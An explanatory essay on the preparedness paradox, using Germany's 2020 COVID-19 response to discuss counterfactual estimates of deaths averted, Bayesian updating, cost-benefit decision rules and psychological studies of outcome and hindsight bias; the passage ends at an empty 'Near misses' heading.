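# Why a successful pandemic response can make the threat look exaggerated, and how to estimate what would have happened without it

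## How a successful response can make a threat look small

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a threat minor because effective action kept the damage small. The idea became familiar during the COVID-19 pandemic, though similar disputes followed the Year 2000 computer problem and the thinning of the ozone layer. Settling such a dispute means comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had not acted, which nobody can observe.

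### Germany in the spring of 2020

Germany restricted public life in three steps in March 2020. Around 9 March, several states cancelled events with more than 1,000 participants. Schools, childcare centres and many shops closed on 16 March. On 23 March, a nationwide contact ban prohibited even small public gatherings and closed restaurants.

Epidemiologists track the effect of such steps with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Researchers at the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, estimated R from the dates on which patients fell ill (an der Heiden and Hamouda, 2020, *Schätzung der aktuellen Entwicklung der SARS-CoV-2-Epidemie in Deutschland*). They assumed that about four days pass between one infection and the next, so they divided the number of new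 illnesses in one four-day period by the number in the four days before it. Their estimate was about 3 in early March and about 1 from 22 March onward. After five rounds of transmission, or twenty days, 100 new infections become 24,300 at an R of 3 but remain at 100 at an R of 1.

Germany's first wave was mild by the standards of large Western countries. By 30 June, according to *The diversity of opinion among general practitioners regarding the threat and measures against COVID-19*, Germany had recorded 8,973 deaths in a population of 83 million, or roughly 108 per million people. The United Kingdom had recorded 40,639 in a population of 67 million, or roughly 607 per million.

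Claims that the measures had been needless began well before the wave was over. On 17 April Stefan Homburg, a professor of public finance in Hannover, gave an interview that went viral. Asia Times reported that he called the lockdown "totally superfluous", pointing to the Robert Koch Institute's own graph, on which R had already dropped below 1 by the day of the contact ban and did not drop further afterwards. He also accused the institute of publishing irresponsibly high estimates of potential deaths, from 300,000 to 1.5 million. In May a German news outlet published an 83-page report by an interior ministry employee, Stephan Kohn (2020), *Coronakrise 2020 aus Sicht des Schutzes Kritischer Infrastrukturen*, which described the crisis as a false alarm. The ministry replied that the report was a private opinion, written without its authorisation, and suspended him. In April the same ministry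 had released a modelling study that, according to Science Feedback's *German Ministry employee makes unsupported claim*, estimated 12,000 German deaths with early and strict measures, and between 300,000 and more than a million with none.

Christian Drosten, the head of virology at Berlin's Charité hospital, was the best-known scientific voice in this argument, and more than a million people regularly downloaded his podcast with the broadcaster NDR. In the episode of 16 April, transcribed in NDR's *Coronavirus-Update Folge 32* (2020), he said that many people, including some in politics, seemed to be betting that the virus would not return once the rules were relaxed. Modellers, however, expected the epidemic to get out of control unless something else replaced the rules. The interviewer later asked him about the complaint that official statistics counted people who had died "with" the virus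 rather than "of" it. Drosten answered that people were using a medical-sounding distinction to make a political point, that none of this was really so bad and "we are paralysing the economy for nothing". He called that connection dangerous, and asked whether such a view would have changed anything about the need for distancing in Italy or New York. Six days later he said Germany might be "completely gambling away the advantage we have had". Pulitzer Center's *How the Pandemic Made This Virologist an Unlikely Cult Figure* (2020) quotes that remark and reports that people who held him responsible for the shutdown had sent him death threats.

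In late May 2020, The Local's *Why Germany's coronavirus 'guru' is being targeted by lockdown critics* described the people who thought the threat was exaggerated as a noisy minority. A later research note, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, suggests that the mild spring and quiet summer may have made it harder for politicians to argue for distancing before the second wave, which accelerated in October. But it also cites surveys in which Germans largely accepted the measures then in force. The German case shows that some people reason this way in public, but we would need other evidence to know how common this reasoning is and whether it changes policy.

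### The name and its neighbours

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. In 1949 the American general Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee to describe the budgeting problem that military readiness could bankrupt a country, but an army without it could not do its job. Business writers use a similar phrase with another meaning. In *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, Day and Dennis use it to describe organisations' tendency to do nothing about credible warnings when the timing and consequences are uncertain.

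The idea has clearer origins in public health. Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, listed the reasons why people praise prevention in principle but resist it in practice, beginning with the invisibility of its success. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, explained in a lecture covered by EpiMonitor's *IOM President Discusses “Paradox of Prevention” At Hopkins Grand Rounds* that prevented illnesses go uncounted because we count only what occurs. The idea spread quickly in March 2020. A blog post, *The Paradox of Preparation*, collected several versions, including the physician James Hamblin's remark that if shutdowns worked perfectly they would later seem like "totally unnecessary overreactions". The journalist Chris Hayes, passing on a doctor's phrase, focused more on how the response looks beforehand. A government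 has to act while there are few cases to get ahead of an exponential curve, so its action looks excessive at the time as well as afterwards. The economist Alex Tabarrok's "prophet's paradox", from Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), is a more recent name for this group of ideas.

Reports on Germany usually called this effect the "prevention paradox". *Coronavirus shutdown protest in Germany* (2020), a blog post of 19 May, notes a *New York Times* article that used the term for the protests. The name is unfortunate because epidemiologists already used it for something else. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease often arise among the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk. Suppose that 5,000 people in a town of 100,000 have a 10% chance of falling ill and the other 95,000 have a 1% chance.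 The high-risk group produces 500 cases and everybody else produces 950. A measure that halves every person's risk prevents 475 cases in the low-risk group, but it lowers each member's risk by only half a percentage point.

Rose's paradox describes where cases come from and holds whether or not anyone misjudges the danger, while the preparedness paradox is a mistake people make after the event. The two overlap because people saved by a measure cannot tell that it saved them. In Rose's town, the measure saved one in 200 low-risk people and did not change the outcome for the other 199. The epidemiologist Mari Armstrong-Hough, also quoted in *The Paradox of Preparation*, told people early in the pandemic that they would never know whether what they did personally had helped.

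A self-defeating prophecy is more closely related to the preparedness paradox. It is a prediction that prompts the actions that stop it from coming true. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants changed their ways, and God spared the city. The term describes the course of events, while the preparedness paradox is a wrong conclusion that onlookers may draw from it. Either can occur without the other, since an audience can understand why a prophecy failed, and people can underestimate a danger that nobody predicted, such as an outbreak that a competent health office contains in a week.

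Much of the dispute over forecasts comes from reading conditional statements as unconditional ones. The interior ministry's study forecast at least 300,000 deaths if Germany took no measures. Germany did take measures, so the death toll of fewer than 9,000 by the end of June neither refutes nor confirms the forecast. When Homburg complains of exaggerated figures, he overlooks that the death toll doesn't refute the forecast, and defenders of the measures can easily overlook that it doesn't confirm the forecast either.

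### One outcome on record, one missing

Statisticians have a simple way of writing this down, which they call potential outcomes. Take a country *i* and a stated response. Let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the number of deaths if the country makes that response and *Y*ᵢ(0) the number if it does not. The deaths averted are then

*Y*ᵢ(0) − *Y*ᵢ(1).

*Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are outcomes for the same country over the same months, with and without the response. A country either responds or does not, so only one of them can be observed. The other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if a specified action had not been taken, or if another had been taken instead. More careful record-keeping in Germany would make *Y*(1) more accurate but would not reveal *Y*(0). Researchers have to estimate *Y*(0) using a model of how the virus spreads, or data from another place or period that resembles Germany closely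 enough.

The table shows two accounts of Germany's first wave. The 300,000 figure is the lower end of the ministry's scenario without measures. The 9,500 figure is a made-up number for a virus that would have done little harm even without measures.

| Account | Deaths with the response | Deaths without it | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted catastrophe | 8,973 | 300,000 | 291,027 |
| Needless precaution | 8,973 | 9,500 | 527 |

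The number of deaths is the only column that anyone can check, and it is the same in both rows. A mild outcome can therefore lead to two opposite errors. One is to conclude from 8,973 deaths that the virus was harmless when the response averted a catastrophe, which leaves people inclined to do less next time. The other is to credit the response with saving hundreds of thousands of lives when the alarm was false, which leaves people inclined to repeat a needless precaution.

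The phrase "preparedness paradox" refers only to the mistake of dismissing a threat after an effective response. Using it as an argument is risky because, by definition, it applies only if the response worked, which is the point in dispute. Hamblin was right that a perfectly effective shutdown would look unnecessary afterwards, but so would a shutdown that really was unnecessary. Calling a particular case an instance of the paradox therefore requires separate reasons to think the response worked.

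It was also unclear in the German argument what counted as the "response". Closures, isolation and distancing are non-pharmaceutical measures, which reduce spread without drugs or vaccines. People may also stay at home, wash their hands more or avoid crowds without a legal order, which is voluntary behaviour change. A Germany without the contact ban, a Germany without any official measures and a Germany in which nobody changed their habits are three different counterfactuals, and the number of deaths averted could differ enormously between them.

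Two analyses of the early German case data reached different conclusions about the effect of the later measures. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, fitted an epidemic model to reported cases and looked for the dates on which the rate of spread changed. They found three drops, around 6, 15 and 23 March, roughly matching the three rounds of measures. They estimated that cases were still growing exponentially after the first two drops and that only the third, around the time of the contact ban, stopped the growth. Wieland (2020), in *Change points in the spread of COVID-19*, also searched for change points and attributed the early March decline to fairly small interventions and voluntary behaviour change. He could not clearly detect any additional effect of the later measures.

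Homburg is partly right about timing. The institute's R for a given date reflects infections several days earlier, so the contact ban cannot have caused the fall to about 1 by 22 March. But this does not show what R would have done in the following weeks without the ban. An der Heiden and Hamouda gave the ban part of the credit for holding R near or below 1, and R had little room to rise. In an earlier version of the estimate, they had put R at 1.2 for 4 April, and they calculated that even an R of 1.3 would double new illnesses in about 11 days. These analyses leave the value of the contact ban uncertain, but someone can doubt the ban's value and still believe that the threat was grave. Wieland's reading does not support Kohn's claim of a false alarm, because people who change their behaviour to avoid a virus are responding to it.

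### Counting the dead

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. Newspapers in 2020 often printed a higher figure, deaths divided by confirmed cases. For Germany on 30 April, that was 6,467 deaths out of 161,539 confirmed cases, or 4%. Many infections are never confirmed, because some people have no symptoms, some with symptoms do not see a doctor, and doctors do not test everyone they see.

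Deaths in an epidemic equal the population times the share infected times the infection fatality rate, so a low toll can reflect either few infections or a low fatality rate. If the virus kills 0.5% of those it infects, 8,973 deaths imply about 1.8 million infections, or some 2% of Germans, with nearly everyone else still vulnerable to a dangerous disease. If it kills 0.02%, the same deaths imply about 45 million infections, more than half the country, which means the disease has already done much of the harm it could. (Both rates are illustrative.) Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate estimate of how many people the virus infected.

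Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. It ignores the cause listed on the death certificate, so it avoids the dispute about dying "of" or "with" the virus. When the interviewer raised it on 16 April, Drosten said that the figure was not yet known for many areas, and that the virus was so clustered geographically that it would have to be measured in very small districts. In its June review, Science Feedback reported 7,755 excess deaths in Germany between 16 March and 10 May, fewer than the confirmed COVID-19 deaths. It took this as a sign that the lockdown had not caused many deaths in other ways, such as through postponed operations.

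Excess mortality compares deaths in a pandemic year with deaths in a year without a pandemic. Readers easily confuse this baseline with the counterfactual used to estimate deaths averted, which is the same pandemic met by a different response. A country can have no excess deaths because the virus was harmless or because the country kept a lethal virus out.

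## What a mild outcome can tell us about the threat and the response

A mild outcome is some evidence that the threat was minor. The strength of that evidence depends on what people did about the threat, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Updating on a mild outcome

Suppose a health ministry thinks, before an epidemic arrives, that there is a 50% chance the threat is severe. A minor threat always ends mildly, with few deaths. A severe threat has an 80% chance of ending mildly if the response works and a 5% chance if there is no response. These numbers are invented. The epidemic passes and few people die.

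Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the revised chance that the threat was severe:

P(severe | mild) = P(severe) × P(mild | severe) ÷ [P(severe) × P(mild | severe) + P(minor) × P(mild | minor)].

With a working response, this comes to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.50), or 44%. With no response, it is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.50), or 5%.

After a working response, then, the ministry should lower its estimate of the chance of a severe threat only slightly, from 50% to 44%, because a severe threat would probably have ended mildly too. Someone who forgets the response uses the second calculation instead of the first and lowers the estimate to 5%, which illustrates the preparedness paradox. People who take the low death toll as confirmation of their fears are also wrong, because a mild outcome never makes a severe threat more likely than it seemed beforehand.

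The calculation also shows why these arguments go on for so long. If the response works, a mild outcome moves a person who was 90% sure that the threat was severe to 88%, and a person who was 10% sure to 8%. They still disagree about as much as before, and each can fairly say that the outcome fits their view.

In practice, nobody is certain that the response works. Suppose it has a 50% chance of working, however severe the threat is, and otherwise has no effect. There are then four possibilities.

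| Threat | Response | Chance beforehand | Probability of a mild outcome | Chance after a mild outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Works | 25% | 0.8 | 28% |
| Severe | Does not work | 25% | 0.05 | 2% |
| Minor | Works | 25% | 1 | 35% |
| Minor | Does not work | 25% | 1 | 35% |

The chance that the threat was severe falls to about 30%, while the chance that the response works rises to about 63%. The second figure rises because a mild outcome nearly rules out a severe threat that met a useless response. But more than half of that 63% comes from the third row, where the response would have worked against a severe threat but the threat was not severe. A government that presents the mild outcome as proof of its success is claiming that its response worked against a severe threat, which is the first row and has a chance of only 28%.

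The two beliefs now depend on each other. If the ministry learns from another source that the threat was severe, its confidence in the response should rise from 63% to 94%. If it learns that the threat was minor, its confidence should return to 50%, because the outcome is then no evidence of whether the response worked.

### Evidence from outside the death count

More detailed figures on deaths may not help, because very different epidemics can produce the same curve. In March 2020 a group at the University of Oxford, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological surveys*, fitted a standard epidemic model to the first 15 days of British deaths. In their model, total deaths by a given date are

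*N* × *ρ* × *θ* × *z*,

where *N* is the population, *ρ* is the share of people at risk of severe disease, *θ* is the chance that such a person dies once infected (about 14%), and *z* is the share of the population infected by about 17 days earlier. With *ρ* at around 1%, the model closely matched the reported deaths and implied that 36% to 40% of the population had caught the virus by 19 March. With *ρ* at around 0.1%, it also matched them closely, but now the virus had arrived almost a week earlier and infected 68%. Multiplying *ρ* by *θ* gives infection fatality rates of about 0.14% and 0.014%, a tenfold difference that the death counts could not settle.

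Lourenço and colleagues therefore called for antibody surveys, which test a sample of people for signs of past infection. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* describes these surveys as a direct way to estimate how many infections routine surveillance missed. For *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (2021), Ward, Atchison and colleagues posted home tests to randomly selected adults and received 105,651 completed tests between 20 June and 13 July 2020. They estimated that 6.0% of adults, or about 3.4 million people, had antibodies. From this and the 30,180 confirmed deaths outside care homes, they estimated an infection fatality rate of 0.90%.

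That is more than six times the higher of the two rates implied by the Oxford model. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some infected people produce few antibodies or lose them, so the true share infected was probably above 6%. But even the 36% figure could be right only if the survey had missed five out of six infections. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, which used regular swab tests of the population instead of antibodies, also gives a high fatality rate, an estimated 0.67% for England in 2020.

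The survey is good evidence against one version of the false-alarm account, in which the virus had already infected most people and killed hardly any of them. More than nine in ten English adults had no detectable antibodies in July, so the first wave ended because something had reduced the spread, not because the virus ran out of people to infect. An antibody survey cannot show whether that was the lockdown, people's own caution or the warmer weather. Separating these takes evidence about the response itself, such as when transmission fell and what happened in places that responded differently.

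Measurements of severity also need to come from the right period. According to *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*, the share of infected people in England who died fell from 0.97% in January 2021 to 0.10% in February 2023. Vaccination contributed to that fall, so taking the 2023 figure as proof that the virus was never very dangerous repeats the mistake of ignoring the effect of the response.

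### Judging the decision and judging the result

Most of this evidence arrives after a government has had to choose its response. Whether it chose well depends on what it could have known at the time, not on how things turned out. Judging a decision by its result, when the result adds nothing about what the government could have known, is called outcome bias.

A simple rule for the first question is that a response is worth its cost when

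*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability, on the evidence available at the time, that the threat is severe. *L* is the loss that a severe threat would cause without the response, and *e* is the share of that loss that the response would prevent. *C* is the loss that the response itself causes, including spending and side effects such as lost schooling and postponed operations. The expected loss is *pL* without the response and *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *C* with it, because the response causes *C* whether or not the threat is severe. The rule follows because the response lowers the expected loss exactly when *peL* is greater than *C*. *L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, so anyone applying the rule must decide how to weigh deaths against money and schooling. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, which a cautious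 government might reject.

Suppose a threat with *p* = 0.1 could cause a loss of £100 billion, and a response costing £2 billion would prevent half of it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × £100 billion, or £5 billion, so the response is clearly worth its cost. Yet there is a 90% chance that the threat is minor and the £2 billion prevents no losses. If a government faces 100 threats like this one and responds to all of them, it spends £200 billion and prevents losses of about £500 billion. All of that benefit comes from about ten threats. The other 90 or so responses turn out to be unnecessary, but the government cannot skip them because it does not know in advance which they will be.

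At these costs, responding is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 4%, which is the £2 billion cost divided by the £50 billion that the response could save. When *p* is just above 4%, about 24 of every 25 justified precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Any precaution that costs little compared with the loss it guards against can be justified even if it will probably prove unnecessary, so finding out afterwards that a threat was minor is weak evidence that the precaution was a mistake.

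By the same arithmetic, if *p* had been 3%, the expected benefit would have been £1.5 billion and the response would have been a poor choice, even if the threat had then turned out to be severe and the response had saved £50 billion. Officials can justify almost any response by overstating *p*, and nobody can detect this from a single mild outcome, though they might from a long record. If each warning really carries an independent 10% chance of a severe threat, the chance that 30 in a row prove minor is about 4%, so a run like that would suggest that the officials had been exaggerating. However, death tolls alone are not enough to establish which threats were minor.

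### Deaths averted compared with what?

Both *L* and *e* depend on what would happen "without the response", and that phrase is ambiguous. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which set out the potential-outcomes approach for statisticians, stresses that the effect of a cause, such as a treatment, is always relative to another cause, so the alternative has to be stated. Ethicists have the same difficulty with individual patients. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* notes that anyone who defines harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been must say which alternative they mean.

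The alternatives include acting later or differently, as well as not acting. An invented example shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Suppose 1,000 people in a large country have just caught a virus, each round of infection takes four days, and 1% of infected people die. The government acts at once and brings R down to 0.8. Over the next five rounds, or 20 days, about 2,700 more people catch the virus and 27 of them die. The table compares this result with four alternatives.

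| What happens instead | R | Deaths | Deaths averted by the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 3 | 3,630 | 3,603 |
| Voluntary behaviour change only | 1.5 | 198 | 171 |
| The same measures, four days later | 3 for one round, then 0.8 | 101 | 74 |
| Different, milder measures | 0.9 | 37 | 10 |

Every row describes the same response to the same virus, yet the deaths averted range from 10 to 3,603. A minister who says acting saved more than 3,000 lives and a critic who says the orders saved fewer than 200 may agree about every fact. If the alternative measures had worked better than the actual ones, the last figure would be negative.

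Comparing the outcome with a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour measures how dangerous the virus is when people ignore it. It is a poor guide to what a government's orders achieved, since people who see hospitals filling up will not carry on as normal. A comparison with voluntary caution alone suits that question better but is harder to estimate. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* that official measures affect transmission mainly by changing behaviour, and that behaviour also responds to the state of the epidemic. Researchers therefore cannot assume that people would have been as cautious without a lockdown as they were under one. People might have been less careful without an order to stay at home, or more careful because more of their neighbours were dying.

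Comparing lockdown dates answers a different question from comparing lockdown with no lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, for instance, is an estimate of how many would have been averted by locking down one week earlier, not of how many more people would have died without a lockdown. Any estimate of deaths averted should state the scenarios it compares, because readers will otherwise assume their own.

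### The objection that nobody can test these claims

Even when the alternative is clearly defined, nobody can observe it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it arises for a single person as much as for a country. His example was a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The school can measure how well she does on that course but not how well she would have done that year on the old one.

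Some statisticians conclude that decisions should not rest on such comparisons at all. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) consider a treatment after which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% of similar patients who go without it. A trial can establish both percentages, but not how many patients recover because of the treatment. That share could be 28%, with nobody harmed, or 49%, with another 21% who would have recovered only if left untreated. These extremes and everything between them fit the data equally well, however large the trial. Dawid and Senn argue that doctors should ignore the question and choose the option with the higher recovery rate, since any other policy based on the same information would lead to fewer recoveries.

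Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, apply the argument to public policy. Officials who consider it worse to harm a person by acting than to fail to save one by not acting will sometimes choose the option with more deaths. No one can check afterwards whether the officials met this standard, because no one can tell which individuals the policy harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud write that basing regulation on such judgements "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics". They present this as a serious problem for the approach but do not endorse either side.

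Ranking pandemic policies by the number of people each one leaves better off could also give inconsistent results, whereas ranking them by average outcome cannot. *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with three ways of managing tuberculosis that have the same average result on a six-point scale. At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A health service that kept switching to whichever option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up with an option that was worse, by the same standard, than the one it started with.

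Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the other side. They prove that a person who cares about what would have happened under each option can still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the person's preferences cover all the potential outcomes and not only the one that occurs. In one of their examples, 86% of defendants avoid rearrest before trial if the judge demands cash bail, and 83% if the judge releases them without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it especially bad for the state to cause harm could reasonably prefer release. A government might likewise give extra weight to deaths caused by its own lockdown. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but the 14% and the 12% still can't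 be observed. Koch and colleagues note that data can determine the expected value of such preferences only for a limited class, those that depend on the results of each option taken separately.

Much of the objection does not apply to pandemic policy. The rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *C* compares expected losses under two courses of action, which is the kind of comparison that Dawid and Senn recommend. We can say that a measure lowers expected deaths by 10,000 without identifying who was saved or assuming that it harmed no one.

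But the objection does apply to claims about a single country's past. A doctor can compare thousands of patients, but there was only one Germany in the spring of 2020, so "Germany averted 291,027 deaths" is a claim about a single case. Chance adds to the difficulty, because one infected person at a crowded party can start a large outbreak. Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes*, note that existing epidemic models predict only the average course of an epidemic under a given policy. They do not show how the actual epidemic would have gone under a different policy with the same chance events. Their method does hold those events fixed, but only by adding assumptions about how they would carry over. It is safer to read most published figures for deaths averted as differences between averages.

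### What researchers can test

The computer scientist Judea Pearl answered an earlier version of Dawid's argument in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000). He regards counterfactual claims as "merely conversational shorthand for scientific predictions". Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Nobody can run two currents through the same resistor at the same moment, but engineers can test the law on other occasions. Similarly, a person whose headache has gone may wonder whether the aspirin was responsible. Pearl translates this into a prediction about whether aspirin will help that person next time. Doctors can test the prediction by following people through repeated headaches, assuming that they do not change in the meantime.

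For a pandemic, this means breaking an estimate into parts that researchers can test separately. The claim that 300,000 Germans would have died without measures depends on the infection fatality rate, the value of R before anyone reacted and the number of people the virus would have reached. Researchers can measure the first two fairly well. The English antibody survey was one such test, and the Oxford group's low-risk scenario failed it despite closely matching the deaths. Memon and colleagues warn that a model can forecast accurately in the short term while resting on wrong assumptions about how the epidemic works. A good match to past deaths is therefore weak support for a model's estimate of what would have happened without measures.

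Behaviour is harder to measure than infection. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which only 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% did not. A modeller who relied on the survey would badly misjudge how much masks had contributed.

Another test is to look at comparable places. If voluntary caution would have been enough in Germany, death rates should have been low in places that relied on it and otherwise resembled Germany in age, crowding and the timing of the first infections. Holland called this kind of approach the statistical solution, which replaces the unobservable effect in one case with an average effect over many. It works best when treatment is assigned at random, but governments do not impose lockdowns at random. A country already in trouble may act more forcefully, which makes forceful measures look useless or harmful. It also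 helps to decide which places are comparable before looking at their deaths, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards to exclude an awkward case.

Infections after a government lifts a measure can also help show how well it was working. Suppose a contact ban is said to hold R at 0.9 when it would otherwise be 1.2. If there are 1,000 new infections in one four-day round, there would be about 590 five rounds later with the ban in place. If the government lifts the ban and the claim is right, there should instead be about 2,500, a difference that would be hard to miss within three weeks.

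Holland compares this kind of test to flicking a light switch, which shows what the switch does only if the light would otherwise have stayed as it was and earlier flicks have no lasting effect. Epidemics meet neither condition fully. The season changes, new variants appear, and the first months of an epidemic leave behind immunity and new habits. If R stays at 0.9 after the ban ends, the ban may never have done much, or people may have kept their distance without it. Records of how many people each person meets would help distinguish these explanations. If R rises to 1.2, that is good evidence for the claim, unless schools reopened in the same week, which could also explain the rise.

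These tests can discredit an estimate or make it more credible, but they cannot confirm the whole figure. Pearl's aspirin example works because headaches come back, but a population's first encounter with a new virus can't be repeated. Someone estimating how many deaths Germany averted can check the fatality rate and the likely effect of a contact ban, but must still assume how Germans would have behaved as the hospitals filled up.

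## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

Anyone who judges a pandemic response afterwards knows how the pandemic turned out. Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects people's judgement, often by writing a short story about a decision and changing only the ending.

### One decision with two endings

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with American undergraduates. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one story, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition that caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. In other versions, the patient made the decision himself or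 had a liver complaint instead.

The students rated the decision and the thinking behind it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A score of 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good choices.

| Decision to operate | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, doctor decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
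| Liver, doctor decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The risk was the same in both versions of each story, so the thinking behind the decision was equally good in both. Yet students rated a decision 0.70 points higher on average across the seven pairs of cases when it ended well. They rated the decision higher in the successful version in 44% of comparisons, higher in the failed version in 9%, and the same in the rest. The experiment may understate the effect, because each student saw both versions and many said they had repeated a rating they remembered.

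Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

A student might suspect that a real doctor knows more than the story mentions. To rule this out, another experiment asked 40 students to rate decisions about bets on a fair roulette wheel, from −30 to 30. In one bet, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, he would still learn how the gamble had turned out. Students rated taking the money 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. When people know what the alternative would have brought, they therefore judge a choice partly by that.

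In the last experiment, each of 111 students in Baron's course on decision making saw only one ending. They imagined another student choosing twice between two decks of cards, where each red card would win $20 for both the participant and the other student. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the four versions, the other student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was sensible after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but it was a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the deck has more. So the student who lost both times had decided better than the student who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

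### When the result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable when the judge knows less than the decision maker did. A bad result is then a clue that the decision maker ignored a warning, and the clue is more useful if officials have reason to hide what they knew. Results also help people estimate unknown odds when they face a series of similar decisions, as with draws from a deck of cards whose makeup they don't know. A court might also punish worse harm more severely to set a clear precedent, a reason unrelated to how well the defendant reasoned. Baron and Hershey count the use of an outcome as a bias only when the judge has all the relevant information the decision maker had.

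Few people who judge a pandemic response are in that position. A citizen who sees a high death toll and suspects that the government missed something is following a sensible rule of thumb, but the rule directs attention to failures. Baron and Hershey remark that we seldom set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. A needless precaution followed by a mild outcome looks like such a policy.

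One of their medical cases involves a needless precaution. A woman has a 5% chance of having cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result would raise her chance of cancer to only about 17%. Neither result could justify immediate treatment, so the X-ray would add expense and danger without being useful. In an experiment, 41 students rated the decision, again on the scale from −30 to 30. On average, they rated taking the X-ray 16.8 when she turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. They rated skipping it −1.0 when she was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.

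The outcome affected the students' judgments, but their liking for the test affected them more. They probably did not calculate the 17% figure, and most people would not either. When a precaution is cheap and sounds prudent, people may approve of it whether or not it could have helped.

### Hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their stories to prevent a different error, hindsight bias. This is the tendency to think, once we know how something ended, that the ending had been likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, he gave people short accounts of a situation and asked how probable the various endings were. He told some of them which ending had occurred and asked them to estimate the probabilities that people who did not know it would give. Their estimates for that ending were higher than the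 probabilities such people actually gave. The details they considered relevant also depended on the ending they had heard.

In the decision rule *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, hindsight bias distorts *p*, the chance of a severe threat as it looked at the time. Outcome bias changes the verdict even when everyone agrees about *p*. If jurors heard the case of the man who died in heart surgery, hindsight bias would lead them to think the doctor should have seen a risk well above 8%, while outcome bias would lead them to condemn the operation even if they accepted the 8% figure. A published forecast partly protects against hindsight bias, because anyone can look up the original figure. It does little about outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even with the odds in front of them.

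Hindsight bias can also occur when a feared event doesn't happen. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) cites a study by Fischhoff and others of Americans' fears of terrorism. After a year without incident, people remembered their earlier estimates of the danger as lower than they had been. Similarly, someone who was frightened in March 2020 might remember in August having been only mildly concerned.

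After a successful response, the two biases should therefore have opposite effects on how people judge it. Hindsight bias makes the danger seem to have been small from the start, so the response looks wasteful. Outcome bias makes a decision look better when it ends well, so a government whose country had few deaths should get more credit than it deserves. The preparedness paradox therefore cannot simply be a form of outcome bias. How people judge the response depends largely on whether they see a mild outcome as a success or as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

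### Near misses

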